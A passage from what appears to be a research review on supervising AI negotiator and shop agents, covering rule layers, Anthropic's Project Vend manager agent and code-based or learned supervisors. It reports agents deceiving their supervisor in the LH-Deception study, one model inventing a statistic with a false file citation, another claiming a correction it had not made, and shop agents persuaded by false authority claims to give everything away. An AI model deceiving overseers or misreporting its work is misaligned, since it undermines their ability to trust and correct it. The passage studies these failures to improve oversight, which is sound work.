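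In the wide zone, every negotiation under the layer ended in agreement, yet 68% of the prices were still outside at least one party's limit. The seller's average surplus was about $60, as much as the entire bargaining zone. Unless some sales were below the floor, the average price was therefore about $140, the buyer's maximum, and many buyers must have paid more than that. A layer that has only the seller's constraints would not stop these overpayments. Catching them would require a second check on the buyer's side, using the buyer's limit.

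The freight study gives stronger evidence that rules reduce flexibility when the price range is narrow, because it has 21,000 negotiations for the formula alone. Its broker may never withdraw an offer. If it has offered $1,850 and the pricing model then lowers the target to $1,840, the broker has to stay at $1,850 and stop conceding. This happened in 23.3% of negotiations where the price range was 1% wide, and in none where it was wider than 7%. Of the affected negotiations, 29.7% ended in agreement, compared with 65.1% overall. Part of that gap must come from the lower target, which would have made a deal harder under any rule.

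### What code can check

Besides prices and quantities, plain code can check discounts and refund amounts, and it can refuse an action that the agent has no authority to take. Shi and colleagues make this easier by requiring the agent to return its proposal as structured data, so the program doesn't have to extract the price from a sentence. The layer should still compare the price field with the message to the buyer. If it raises the field to $90 but leaves $85 in the message, the buyer will reasonably expect to pay $85.

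Wording is harder to check with rules. In Li and Shi's used-car case, the agent fails if it even admits that a minimum price exists, and "I can neither confirm nor deny" counts as an admission. A price check would miss that sentence because it contains no price. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a support agent's explanation of a refund sounds like a promise to pay one. Both cases need a model or a person to judge the wording.

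Code checks exact requirements more reliably than a model does. Nakatsu and Wang had a model review sales messages against written rules and a program check the messages for required terms. In five runs, the agents wrote a message to rescue a stalled conversation. The model approved four of these five messages, but the program rejected all five.

This was a small test that a company ran on its own product, and the design put the model at a disadvantage. The model's instructions left out at least one of the terms that the program required, and the program was stricter than the simulated customer, who might have accepted some of the messages it rejected. The result supports the researchers' advice to put a known, exact condition into code rather than rely on a judge to infer it, but it doesn't show that model judges overlook obvious breaches.

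Code can also do harm when it edits text without regard to its meaning. In the same study, a program enforced a length limit by cutting off the ends of 19 of the 95 messages. In a negotiation, the missing text could be the condition attached to an offer.

It is sensible for code to make the final decision on numbers and permissions, and for a model to judge the wording of whatever passes. Failures of the two checks need different repairs. If a price of $85 is invalid, a program can immediately replace it with the nearest valid price, but a misleading sentence has no obvious replacement, so someone has to write a new one.

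## A managing agent over a selling agent in a real shop

A fixed rule can't determine whether a customer with a complaint deserves a refund, so a designer might leave such decisions to a managing agent. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash supervised Claudius, an agent that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. Discounts fell sharply, but Seymour Cash granted about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. The shop became profitable during this phase, though probably for reasons other than Seymour Cash's supervision.

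In the first phase, Claudius had run the shop alone on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic found that customers talked it into discounts and free items, that it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and that the business lost money.

### Targets, approvals and a margin rule

Customers ask Claudius for products and haggle over prices on Slack, a workplace chat application. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built and ran the shop with Anthropic. In *Reality*, a June 2026 podcast episode from Latent Space, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says that Claudius behaved like a helpful assistant and tended to agree when people asked for free items. The team therefore added a second agent whose prompt strongly emphasised profit.

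The two agents talked in their own Slack channel. Seymour had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back on them. One of Seymour's messages also set two rules: all financial decisions needed its approval, and no price could leave a margin below 50%. The margin is the share of the price that remains after paying for the item:

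margin = (price − cost) / price

An item that costs $10 must therefore sell for at least $20. This is a hard limit, but Anthropic mentions no program that checked it. Both rules seem to have been only instructions from one model to another. Purchases had a firmer barrier, because Claudius could not pay suppliers itself and had to go through a person.

The business did not keep to the margin rule on everything it sold. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart showing that hats with the shop's own branding sold at a loss of about 50%. Clothius, a third agent, handled custom merchandise, including the hats, so it may never have received a rule that Seymour sent to Claudius. Anthropic says it isn't sure why the hats were so cheap.

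Under the approval rule, one model escalates decisions to another. The rule covers only the decisions that Claudius identifies as financial and sends to Seymour, and Seymour may have little information about the customer beyond what Claudius writes.

Seymour's arithmetic was also unreliable. In the message with the two rules, it gave a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap was actually $12,350.80. An error of about $64 is harmless in a motivational message, but a similar error in a margin calculation could lead Seymour to approve a sale at a loss.

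### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Seymour began managing Claudius, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour denied over 100 requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many.

The high approval rate doesn't prove that the manager was too soft, because Claudius may have stopped asking for unreasonable discounts. Checking this would require reviewing a sample of the approved requests, and Anthropic reports no such review. The rise in refunds and credits is more worrying because, as Anthropic notes, the shop loses all the revenue from a sale when it gives a refund or credit, but only part of it when it gives a discount.

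Suppose a customer pays $20 for an item that cost the shop $10, then asks for 25% off because it arrived late. At $15 the margin would be only a third, so the margin rule forbids the discount. The rule still allows a refund, because a refund leaves the listed price at $20. The shop would have made $5 with the discount, but it loses $10 if it refunds the full price and the customer keeps the item.

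The same thing can happen to the shop's total losses. The table applies the changes that Anthropic reports to invented starting numbers and costs.

| Concession | Cost of each | Before the manager | With the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $3 | 100 ($300) | 20 ($60) |
| Free items | $10 | 10 ($100) | 5 ($50) |
| Refunds | $15 | 10 ($150) | 30 ($450) |
| Store credits | $10 | 10 ($100) | 20 ($200) |
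| Total | | $650 | $760 |

In this example, discounts fall by 80%, but the shop gives away $110 more. If it had started with 200 discounts instead of 100, the total would have fallen from $950 to $820. Anthropic doesn't publish the amounts, so the total in the real shop may have risen or fallen. It also reports changes in the number of concessions, not the number per sale. The business opened new machines in San Francisco, New York and London, so some of the extra refunds may reflect extra orders.

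A supervisor of negotiator agents could easily create the same problem. If it checks only the unit price, a seller's agent under pressure may offer free delivery, longer payment terms or a generous returns policy instead of a lower price. Applying the limit to the value of the whole deal would be safer. In the shop, that would mean calculating the margin on the money left after refunds, credits and free items.

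### The same model in both roles

Anthropic says Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which it finds unsurprising because both agents ran on the same model. In its report on the first phase, Anthropic had already suggested that agents based on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons.

In the clearest example, an engineer asked Claudius to agree immediately on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Seymour praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions in January at the market price, and the two sides would settle the difference between that price and $0.65. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would owe $60. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. Seymour then cancelled the plan.

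A second reviewer adds little protection if it tends to miss the same problems as the first. Suppose Claudius misses 10% of bad deals. If the manager also misses 10%, independently of Claudius, only 1% of bad deals get past both. But if the manager misses 80% of the bad deals Claudius misses, 8% get past both.

Seymour also wrote to the engineer directly and drew up the contract. By then it was negotiating, and no other agent was supervising it.

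If the manager ran on a different model from the seller, the two would probably share fewer mistakes. They would still share some, since models from different companies learn from similar texts and may all be too eager to please. Neither phase of the project tested two different models together.

### How a strict manager became lenient

Seymour was strict at first. Axel Backlund, the other founder of Andon Labs, told Latent Space that Claudius would then describe a customer's difficult situation, Seymour would agree to an exception, and after some discussion the two would hold the same view.

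Petersson hypothesizes that both models are still helpful assistants underneath, regardless of their prompts. When they talk to each other for hours, their own messages fill the context and crowd out information from the business, and they return to their usual behaviour. The team sometimes woke up to find the agents had talked all night. In one exchange, Seymour celebrated a run of 12 hours and 47 minutes as "eternal transcendence", and Claudius replied with a list of congratulations. Anthropic eventually stopped most of this with more forceful prompts.

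The growing leniency was harder to recognise as a fault than the nightly chats, because each exception came with a reason. A supervisor that reads its own past exceptions may treat them as precedents. A designer could instead start a new conversation for every request and give the manager only the rule, the accounts and the customer's original messages. The manager would then have no record of the same customer's earlier appeals, so a program would need to count past exceptions. Nobody seems to have tested this design on a managing agent.

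### Procedures and better tools

Anthropic believes that mandatory procedures helped more than the manager did. In the first phase, Claudius often answered a product request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, its prompt required it to check both with its research tools before answering. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

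This makes sense because the check gives the agent new information before it commits to a price. Claudius could also see what the shop had paid for each item in stock, which made it less likely to accidentally sell at a loss. A manager running on the same model can give a second opinion, but it may have no information that Claudius lacks.

However, Anthropic's ranking of the changes is a judgement from experience, not the result of a controlled test. Several other things changed in the same period:

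- Claudius moved from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5.
- It gained a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering.
- Anthropic rewrote its prompts, which also reduced unwise discounts.
- Clothius took over custom merchandise, and Anthropic credits its success partly to the clear division of work.
- Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

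Anthropic says there was no clear boundary between the two phases because it kept changing the system throughout. According to The Decoder, the weekly results show heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. We can't separate the manager's effect from that of the other changes based on this timing. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have made money in spite of the manager.

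Anthropic had shops in three cities, so it could have run a better test fairly easily. It could have kept the model, tools and prompts the same in every shop and switched the manager on and off in alternate weeks, starting with a different city each time. Profit per sale, after all concessions, would then have shown whether the manager was worth having.

### The newsroom trial

Anthropic also lent the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters tried to break it. Joanna Stern describes the three-week trial, which began in mid-November 2025, in an article republished by To Vima. The first version had no manager and ran on Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while only a few people were using it. After nearly 70 journalists joined, they persuaded it to set every price to zero, and it was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

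After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added a manager, Seymour. Seymour ended the free offers, and for a while Claudius turned down requests for price cuts and special orders. Then a journalist made false claims about who had authority over the business. Claudius believed the claims and passed them on to Seymour, which discussed them with Claudius and gave in, and everything was free again.

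Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window had filled up, which makes it easier for a model to lose track of its goals and rules. How the claim reached Seymour probably mattered too, because it came from an agent that had already accepted it, and Seymour then discussed it with that agent. Something similar had happened inside Anthropic during a vote on the manager's name, when Claudius announced that a staff member had become the real CEO. The people running the project had to step in to put Seymour in charge.

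Neither agent should have been able to change who was in charge because of something said in a conversation. A principal could list the people with authority on a settings page that customers and agents can't edit, and have a program check every approval against that list. If a supplier then wrote that the buyer's director had already agreed to a higher price, the message would not count as approval, even if the negotiator believed it. The check would prevent mistakes about who may approve a request, but the supervisor could still misjudge the request's merits.

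The trial doesn't show how much the manager helped, because the model changed at the same time and the journalists had practice manipulating it by the second week. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic's customers use. Ordinary shoppers would put less effort into manipulating the model than these reporters did, but a counterparty in a large deal has a financial reason to try just as hard.

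### When the supervisor relies on the agent's reports

In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a supervisor that relies heavily on what the supervised agent submits. The supervised agent, called the performer, works through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, from market analysis to a launch plan. Half the time, an event adds pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrives within two weeks.

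The supervisor, running on GPT-5-mini, reads each submission, scores its trust in the performer, its satisfaction with the work and its comfort with the relationship, each from −1 to 1, and then sends feedback. A task is complete when satisfaction reaches 0.2, and the performer has at most three attempts. The supervisor remembers earlier rounds and keeps the project's files, but it never sees the performer's reasoning. After all the tasks, a separate auditor running on GPT-5 reads the whole history and flags the rounds it considers deceptive.

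Xu and colleagues tested 11 models, with 20 runs each. The table shows five of them.

| Performer | Deceptive rounds | Supervisor's trust | Supervisor's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 41% | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 79% | −0.90 | −0.43 |

Trust was generally lower for models that deceived more often, so the supervisor did notice a good deal. But gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3-0324 had almost the same rate of deception, and the supervisor treated them very differently. Its average satisfaction with gpt-oss-120b was above the level needed to complete a task. It also trusted o3 more than Claude Sonnet 4, although o3 deceived it about twice as often. (That gap in trust is only about two standard errors, so it may partly be luck.)

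OpenAI made o3, gpt-oss-120b and the supervisor's model, which might suggest a shared blind spot. But OpenAI also made GPT-4o, whose trust score was −0.75.

The auditor's labels are reasonably reliable. On 155 rounds that three people also labelled, its agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But its definition of deception is broad and includes presenting outside information as if it came from the project's files, which may sometimes be careless citation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

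The supervisor's feedback often had no effect. The supervisor told Gemini 2.5 Pro to name the round whenever it cited a document from an earlier task. Two tasks later, Gemini wrote that it had "internalized the requirements" for traceable sources but left out the round again, and it was still leaving it out three tasks after that. A supervisor that accepted such statements as proof of correction would have stopped following up too early.

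In another run, the supervisor approved work by Qwen3-235B that cited earlier files without giving their source. In the next task, the model invented a 33% figure for customers lost for a particular reason and cited a file that doesn't contain it. A program could have searched the file for the number.

Every condition in the experiment had a supervisor, so the results can't show whether feedback reduced deception overall. They do show some benefit from reading the whole history. For four models, Xu and colleagues compared the auditor with a version that saw only the step after each event. With the full history, the auditor flagged a larger share of rounds as deceptive, by 7.1 percentage points on average and 12.6 points for GPT-4o.

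DeepSeek V3.1 did worse under greater pressure. Its rate rose from 21% with mild events to 48% with critical ones. GPT-4o's rate rose from 46% to 65% and then fell to 51% at the critical level, where its output tended to include reminders to itself to be honest. The samples are small and the margins of error wide, but the results are a reason for caution about a manager that sets ambitious targets and then relies on the agent to report whether it has met them. In a shop, a program can instead read revenue figures directly from the payment system.

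A customer's reason for wanting a refund is harder to verify. If the manager reads only the selling agent's summary, the agent can leave out whatever weakens the request. If the manager reads the customer's messages, it has better evidence, but the customer can manipulate it directly. Showing the manager the original messages is probably still better, provided that nothing in them can change its rules or authority.

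### Trials in 2026

Anthropic and Andon Labs do not appear to have published a comparison of the same shop with and without a managing agent. Andon Labs has instead opened larger businesses, including Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Ryan reports that Luna had a budget of $100,000 and uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive, choosing the products and their prices. Its authority over staff is more limited. Luna hired two full-time workers, but according to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

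Willison (2026) reports that an agent called Mona, in the company's café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff put its stranger purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame". They could see at once what was wrong with these orders, but they saw them only after Mona had placed them.

Claudius and Seymour are still running, now on a newer Sonnet model. Backlund says Seymour now runs new projects and Claudius handles daily requests. Claudius also quotes too-low prices less often, so it needs less supervision. The founders skim the agents' logs and sometimes have models read them, but Backlund told Latent Space that they probably miss some things.

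In one recent case, Seymour ordered Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour was going to handle the purchase itself. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until it had finished. Its cheerful confirmation appeared directly below the order to stop. Seymour complained that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders, but this one had arrived too late for Claudius to follow. A more obedient model would have made the same purchase. Preventing it would have required the checkout to wait for Seymour's approval.

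## Guidance messages to agents on other kinds of task

Seymour's order arrived after the purchase it was meant to stop, which shows that a corrective message needs good timing as well as good content. Researchers have measured the effects of both more closely on research and coding tasks than in bargaining, partly because a program can check an answer or a bug fix. Their results suggest that specific advice works much better than stock messages, and that unnecessary advice can ruin work that was going well. These results may not carry over to bargaining, because a message that gets a stuck coding agent moving could push a stubborn negotiator into a concession.

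### SupervisorAgent's filter and four actions

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, describe SupervisorAgent, which watches teams of agents that search the web, read documents and write code. Running a second model on every step would be expensive, so plain code first looks for four situations:

1. A subordinate agent has delivered its final report.
2. A step has produced an error.
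3. The agent may be wasting effort. It has made the same tool call five times in a row, or it has reached a routine check, which comes every eight steps.
4. A tool has returned more than 3,000 characters.

If none of these applies, the step passes without any model reading it. Otherwise the supervisor's model reads the overall task, the agent's own task, its recent actions and a summary of the latest step. If the problem is wasted effort, it also reads the history of the whole team. It then chooses one of four actions, from the mildest to the most intrusive:

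- **Approve:** the agent continues, because the repetition seems productive.
- **Guide:** the supervisor adds a hint below the text that the agent has just received from a tool.
- **Correct the input:** the supervisor replaces that text with a cleaned version and a note about the change.
- **Verify:** another agent checks the facts or debugs the code, and the supervisor adds its findings.

The supervisor's options depend on the situation. After an error, it can do anything except approve. For a long tool output, it can only correct the input. When it suspects wasted effort, it can only approve or guide. For example, it might suggest a keyword search to an agent that keeps paging down through a long document.

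Correcting the input would be risky in a negotiation because much of the input is the other party's messages. If a supervisor shortened "$560 if you collect it by Friday" to "$560", the buyer's agent could accept an offer the seller had not made. In a milder version of this problem, Lin and colleagues found that aggressive cleaning sometimes hurt performance because it removed details agents had been using, such as page structure and signs that a text was cut off.

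### Where the token savings come from

Lin and colleagues tested the system on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agents solved 50.91% of the questions both with and without the supervisor, but the supervisor reduced average use by 29.68%, from about 528,000 tokens per question to 371,000. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge for each one.

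The paper also reports a saving of 40.49%, which leaves out the supervisor's own tokens. The supervised team used about 314,000 tokens per question and the supervisor about 57,000. Counting both, the net saving was 29.68%, which is the relevant figure for cost. The net saving was 16.62% when the team had two attempts at each question and 26.45% when it had three.

Much of the saving came from shortening long tool outputs, such as web pages. Without that function, the saving fell to 15.96%. Without error correction or guidance, the success rate dropped to about 48%, or four or five fewer correct answers out of 165, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for shortening tool outputs than for sending corrective messages.

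Negotiators exchange short messages, so a supervisor would have little text to trim. If the supervisor's model reread the whole conversation on every turn, it would process about as much text as the negotiator and could nearly double the cost. A filter in plain code would avoid most of that expense by calling the model only for drafts that look risky. But the filter could miss soft departures such as a misleading sentence, which produces no error and may be very short.

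### LivePlan's monitor and adviser

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, separate the decision to intervene from the choice of advice. They argue that a model asked to find and fix problems tends to find one even when the agent is doing well. Their system, LivePlan, therefore monitors the agent with plain code and uses a language model to advise it.

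The agents repair reported bugs in large software projects. Each agent should find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a fix (a patch) and test it. LivePlan then works as follows:

1. The agent proposes its next action.
2. Before the action runs, the monitor adds it to a provisional record and looks for ten patterns of unproductive behaviour. If it finds none, the action runs.
3. If it finds one, the system selects a stock message for that pattern. If at least five steps have passed since the adviser last wrote, the adviser writes a specific message instead, using the bug report, the recent steps, the previous advice and the stock message.
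4. For a serious pattern, the system rejects the action and gives the agent the message. For a less serious one, the action runs and the agent gets the message afterwards.

The serious patterns are skipping a phase, such as submitting an untested patch, and repeating steps without making progress. The less serious ones include spending seven steps in a row in the same phase. The researchers chose seven based on runs without a supervisor, in which the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps in successful runs and 7.61 in failed ones. Because these averages are close, many successful runs probably also spend more than seven steps in a phase, which is a good reason to give advice at this point without blocking the action.

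LivePlan can block at most five actions in a row. After that, it lets the next one run even if it is just as bad, so that the agent doesn't stall forever.

### What timing and wording contribute

Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with two reduced versions, one that kept the monitor but sent only stock messages and one that dropped the monitor and consulted the adviser every five steps. The table shows the share of tasks solved in the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs. "Stable" tasks are those where two runs without a supervisor had the same result. Looking only at these tasks removes some of the effect of luck.

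| Agent | Tasks | No supervisor | Stock messages | Adviser every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All | 21.76% | 25.00% | 28.79% | 34.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | All | 13.17% | 18.94% | 26.14% | 28.41% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | All | 52.5% | 54.17% | 54.54% | 57.95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Stable | 19.82% | 20.27% | 23.87% | 27.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stable | 8.92% | 12.68% | 18.31% | 18.78% |
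| MiniMax-M2.5 | Stable | 52.99% | 52.99% | 54.27% | 56.41% |

Specific wording seems to matter more than the trigger. LivePlan solved 232 of the 669 stable cases, compared with 196 with stock messages and 219 with advice every five steps. Specific advice therefore added 36 solutions, while the trigger added only 13, which could be chance. With Gemini, the trigger added only one.

The trigger's benefit is clearer in the number of tasks that agents solved alone but failed with supervision. Across the three agents, runs with advice every five steps solved 99 tasks that the agent had failed alone, but failed 44 that it had solved alone. With LivePlan, the figures were 92 and 11. Chance explains some of these changes, since repeating a run without a supervisor changed the result for roughly 12% to 20% of tasks. But chance affects both methods equally, so the gap between 44 and 11 suggests that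 badly timed advice does harm.

In one run, the agent had just opened the code that contained the bug when its five-step review came due. The adviser wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug and told it to keep exploring. Five steps later, the adviser suggested writing a patch, but by then the agent had decided to stop.

More ambitious advice can do even more harm. An earlier system, SAGE, reads a finished attempt, writes a new plan and has the agent start again. Two of the three agents solved fewer tasks with SAGE than with no supervisor. In one plan, SAGE told the agent to write code in a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never produced a patch. LivePlan's adviser recommends only the next step, so a mistake has less time to affect later work.

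The advisers (GPT-5.2-Codex and MiniMax-M3) were stronger than the agents, and the researchers consider this essential. Some of the benefit of specific advice may therefore come from the advisers' greater programming ability. The study doesn't test the advisers alone on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much. A company that can afford a stronger model to advise its negotiator should also try using that model as the negotiator.

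An agent can still fail after receiving good advice. In one failed run, the adviser correctly named all five parts of the repair. The agent made some of the changes, later reversed one after concluding it was wrong, and submitted an incomplete patch. The supervisor needs to check what the agent does after a message, since the agent may follow only part of it.

Interventions can still be common with a trigger. LivePlan called its adviser in 83% to 94% of runs on these tasks, though only about 1.5 to 3 times per run. The version without a monitor called it about 3 to 7 times per run.

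### A supervisor that learns when to intervene

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) train a supervisor from the results of its own interventions. In their team of agents, a planner divides up a question, two searchers gather evidence, a verifier checks it and a summariser writes the answer. Before an agent hands over its work, the supervisor can let the work through without comment, send it back with feedback to be redone, or let it through with a note for the next agent.

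It decides in two stages. The model first judges whether an intervention at this point would strongly affect the final answer, and the system reads the probabilities that it assigns to "yes" and "no":

*v* = *p*(yes) / (*p*(yes) + *p*(no))

The chance of an intervention depends on *v* and a threshold *τ*, which the designer can change at any time:

*P*(intervene) = *σ*(logit *v* − logit *τ*)

Here logit *x* = log(*x* / (1 − *x*)), and *σ* turns the result back into a probability. If *v* is 0.8, the supervisor intervenes 80% of the time with a threshold of 0.5 and 50% of the time with a threshold of 0.8. This stage takes about 0.3 seconds. If the supervisor intervenes, the same model reasons about the problem and writes a message, which takes about 30 seconds.

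To train the supervisor, the researchers return to a point in an earlier run and try four different interventions. They let the agents finish twice after each one, and twice with no intervention. Each ending gets a score, mainly for how many words the answer shares with the correct one. If *b* is the average score without an intervention and *R*<sub>j</sub> the average after intervention *j*, the importance of that point is

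*q* = (1/4) × Σ |*R*<sub>j</sub> − *b*|

Suppose the agents score 0.40 without help, and 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20 after the four interventions. Then *q* is 0.20. The first stage learns to rank points by *q*. The writing stage learns to favour interventions that beat the average of all five scores, which is 0.48 here, so it would favour the first two.

Because *q* ignores the direction of the change, a point where every intervention does harm ranks as high as one where every intervention helps. Once the first stage has chosen to intervene, the writing stage has no option to send nothing. In a negotiation, this could mean interrupting an agent whose next message is crucial and already good. SupervisorAgent's option to approve a step after reading it is safer.

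Training made a large difference. The team scored 42.49 points without a supervisor, and the table shows how that changed.

| Frequency of intervention | Untrained supervisor | Trained supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter of agent turns | −1.04 | +3.90 |
| Every handover | −7.14 | +5.34 |

When the untrained supervisor intervened at every handover, the average number of agent turns rose from 9.2 to 24.1, because agents kept redoing their work. In a separate test with one search agent, the trained supervisor did better when it intervened more often, adding 6.66 points with about one note per question and 17.11 points at the highest frequency. Frequent messages can therefore help, but only if the supervisor's judgement is good enough.

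Even the trained supervisor lowered scores on two of the three sets of simple questions in the team experiment. On one set, the score fell from 46.0 to 43.2 when the supervisor intervened at every handover. The agents had 7 billion parameters and the supervisor 8 billion, so a current frontier negotiator might gain much less from supervision.

The method would also be hard to apply to bargaining. It needs a score for each ending, and a score based on price would reward profitable lies, as in the rewriting experiment. Subtracting points for departures would work only if someone could detect them reliably. The training also returns repeatedly to the same moment, which is possible only with a simulated counterpart.

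### MERIT puts the feedback in the prompt

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, do work on bargaining, but their feedback doesn't come from a supervisor. They put a scoring formula in the buyer's prompt before the talks, and the buyer uses it during the talks to judge possible deals. The formula is

score = 1.0139 × *CS* + 0.8812 × *NP* + 1.1049 × *AR*

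- *CS* is the buyer's gain as a share of the possible gain: (budget − deal price) / (budget − seller's cost).
- *NP* is how far the buyer has brought the price down: (opening price − deal price) / (opening price − seller's cost).
- *AR* measures how similar the purchased item is to the one the buyer wanted. It is 1 for the same item.

The researchers chose the weights so that the score would match the preferences of people who compared pairs of negotiations. The buyer has to guess the seller's cost. With a budget of $500 and an opening price of $550, a deal at $450 for the right item scores about 2.20 if the cost is $400, but about 1.88 if it is $350. A buyer who lowers its guess therefore has a reason to keep bargaining.

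Six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted as buyers, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller. The baseline prompt contained only an instruction for the buyer to think before acting.

| Market | Average score | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| One product | 1.582 → 1.747 | 96.4% → 96.6% |
| Several similar products | 1.541 → 1.789 | 92.0% → 96.1% |

Buyers predictably score higher on a formula when they have it in their prompt. The increase in deals with several products is better evidence, although the same prompt tells the buyer to avoid a failed deal. Another model, judging from the buyer's point of view, usually preferred the negotiations with the formula. None of these measures shows whether the buyers followed their guidelines, and most of the markets explicitly allowed deception.

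Oh and colleagues also use feedback after negotiations end, by training a small model on finished dialogues that people preferred. The model's average score rose from 0.986 to 1.459 when several products were available, but only from 1.325 to 1.332 with one product.

A real supervisor could recalculate such a score on every turn and send it to the buyer. But if the score used the seller's true cost, the buyer could work backwards to find that cost. The supervisor would therefore have to estimate the cost from public information, as the buyer already does.

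### When standing still is a strategy

The coding and search systems treat repetition as a warning sign, but in a negotiation, repeating an offer may be what the principal wants. Suppose the laptop buyer has offered $560 four times and the seller is holding at $590. If the supervisor tells the buyer's agent to try something else because repetition isn't working, the agent will probably offer more. If it settles at $575, the supervisor has cost its principal $15. A seller who knows that the supervisor sends this message after four rounds can hold at $590 until then.

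Some repetition is still pointless, as in the deadlocks among weaker models. If the guidelines don't limit the number of rounds without movement, the supervisor could ask the agent to consider whether a deal is possible within its limit, and tell it that it may hold its price.

The right threshold probably also differs by market. A principal could use past negotiations to choose one, as the LivePlan researchers did with coding runs, but would first have to decide which negotiations went well. A code patch can be tested, but a long negotiation that ended without a deal may have been a failure or a sensible refusal, and the buyer and seller may disagree about which.

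A buyer and a seller can agree more easily on whether an agent departed from its guidelines than on whether it got a good deal. Both can accept that a buyer's agent broke its $600 limit, even though the seller would have liked the sale. The best way to judge a supervisor's messages is therefore by whether the agent's next draft follows the guidelines and whether the agent repeats the same departure later. The price still matters to the principal, but it is a separate measure.

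### Messages before and after an offer

LivePlan's pre-execution check suits negotiation well, but its division between serious and less serious patterns needs to change. A negotiator can't take back an offer the seller has accepted or a limit it has revealed, whereas a coding agent can usually undo an unwise edit and loses only a few steps if advice comes late. The supervisor should therefore hold any draft that makes a commitment or reveals private information until it passes the checks. Advice about pace or style can wait until after the message is sent.

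The limit on blocking also has to work differently in a negotiation. If a buyer's agent proposed $610 six times in a row, LivePlan's rule would let the sixth offer through. Once the retries run out, the system should instead repeat the last valid offer, end the talks or escalate to a person.

Nearly all retries after ToolGuard's rejections failed, but better messages might help. For a hard limit, plain code can write a specific message such as "You offered $610, but your maximum is $600. Offer $600 or less and do not mention the maximum." Filling two numbers into a template takes almost no compute and won't introduce an invented fact. For a soft departure, a model has to point to the misleading sentence and explain what is wrong with it. The supervisor should quote the guideline and the draft where it can, because an agent may follow a wrong instruction as closely as SAGE's agent followed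 the one to look for the missing file.

Messages also differ in how long the agent can see them. Shen and colleagues show each note to the single search agent for one action and then remove it, while LivePlan leaves its advice in the agent's history. A negotiator needs to see "do not mention your maximum" for the rest of the talks, but "wait for the seller's reply" may be wrong a turn later. None of these experiments compares the two approaches using the same messages.

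A note for the next agent is the hardest kind of guidance message to apply to negotiation. In a search team, the next agent shares the sender's goal and can use a warning about weak evidence, but in a negotiation the next agent is the other party, so the note alerts that party and may harm the sender's principal.

Researchers could test much of this with existing negotiation simulators. They could pause a simulated negotiation when the agent drafts something that departs from the guidelines, then continue from that point many times under each of four conditions: no message, a stock message, a specific message or a replaced offer. They should do the same with drafts that follow the guidelines, since coding agents sometimes failed after advice they didn't need. Liu and colleagues recommend repeated paired runs of this kind for coding agents, because one run isn't enough to separate the effect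 of a message from luck.

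## Handing a negotiation to a person

The supervisor has to escalate to a person when a corrective message can't settle the matter, such as when the agent keeps making the same mistake or the other party asks for something that only the principal can grant. In the rule layer that Shi and colleagues tested, "escalation" instead meant that a fixed rule replaced the price. Researchers have designed handovers to a person for negotiations, but nobody appears to have measured how well one works with real reviewers. Research on other kinds of agent suggests that the supervisor should escalate selectively, because people review badly when they get too many requests.

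### The GAIA framework

The most detailed design seems to be the GAIA framework for business negotiation, which Zhao and Li published in November 2025. Besides the principal, it has a delegate (the negotiator agent) and a counterparty (the other side). An optional critic, another model, suggests tactics to the delegate, and an optional moderator looks for safety problems. The principal's corrections take priority over the critic's suggestions, so if the principal has ruled out relocation assistance for a new employee, the delegate ignores the critic's suggestion to offer it.

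The delegate may not bargain until it has gathered enough information:

completeness = facts known / facts required

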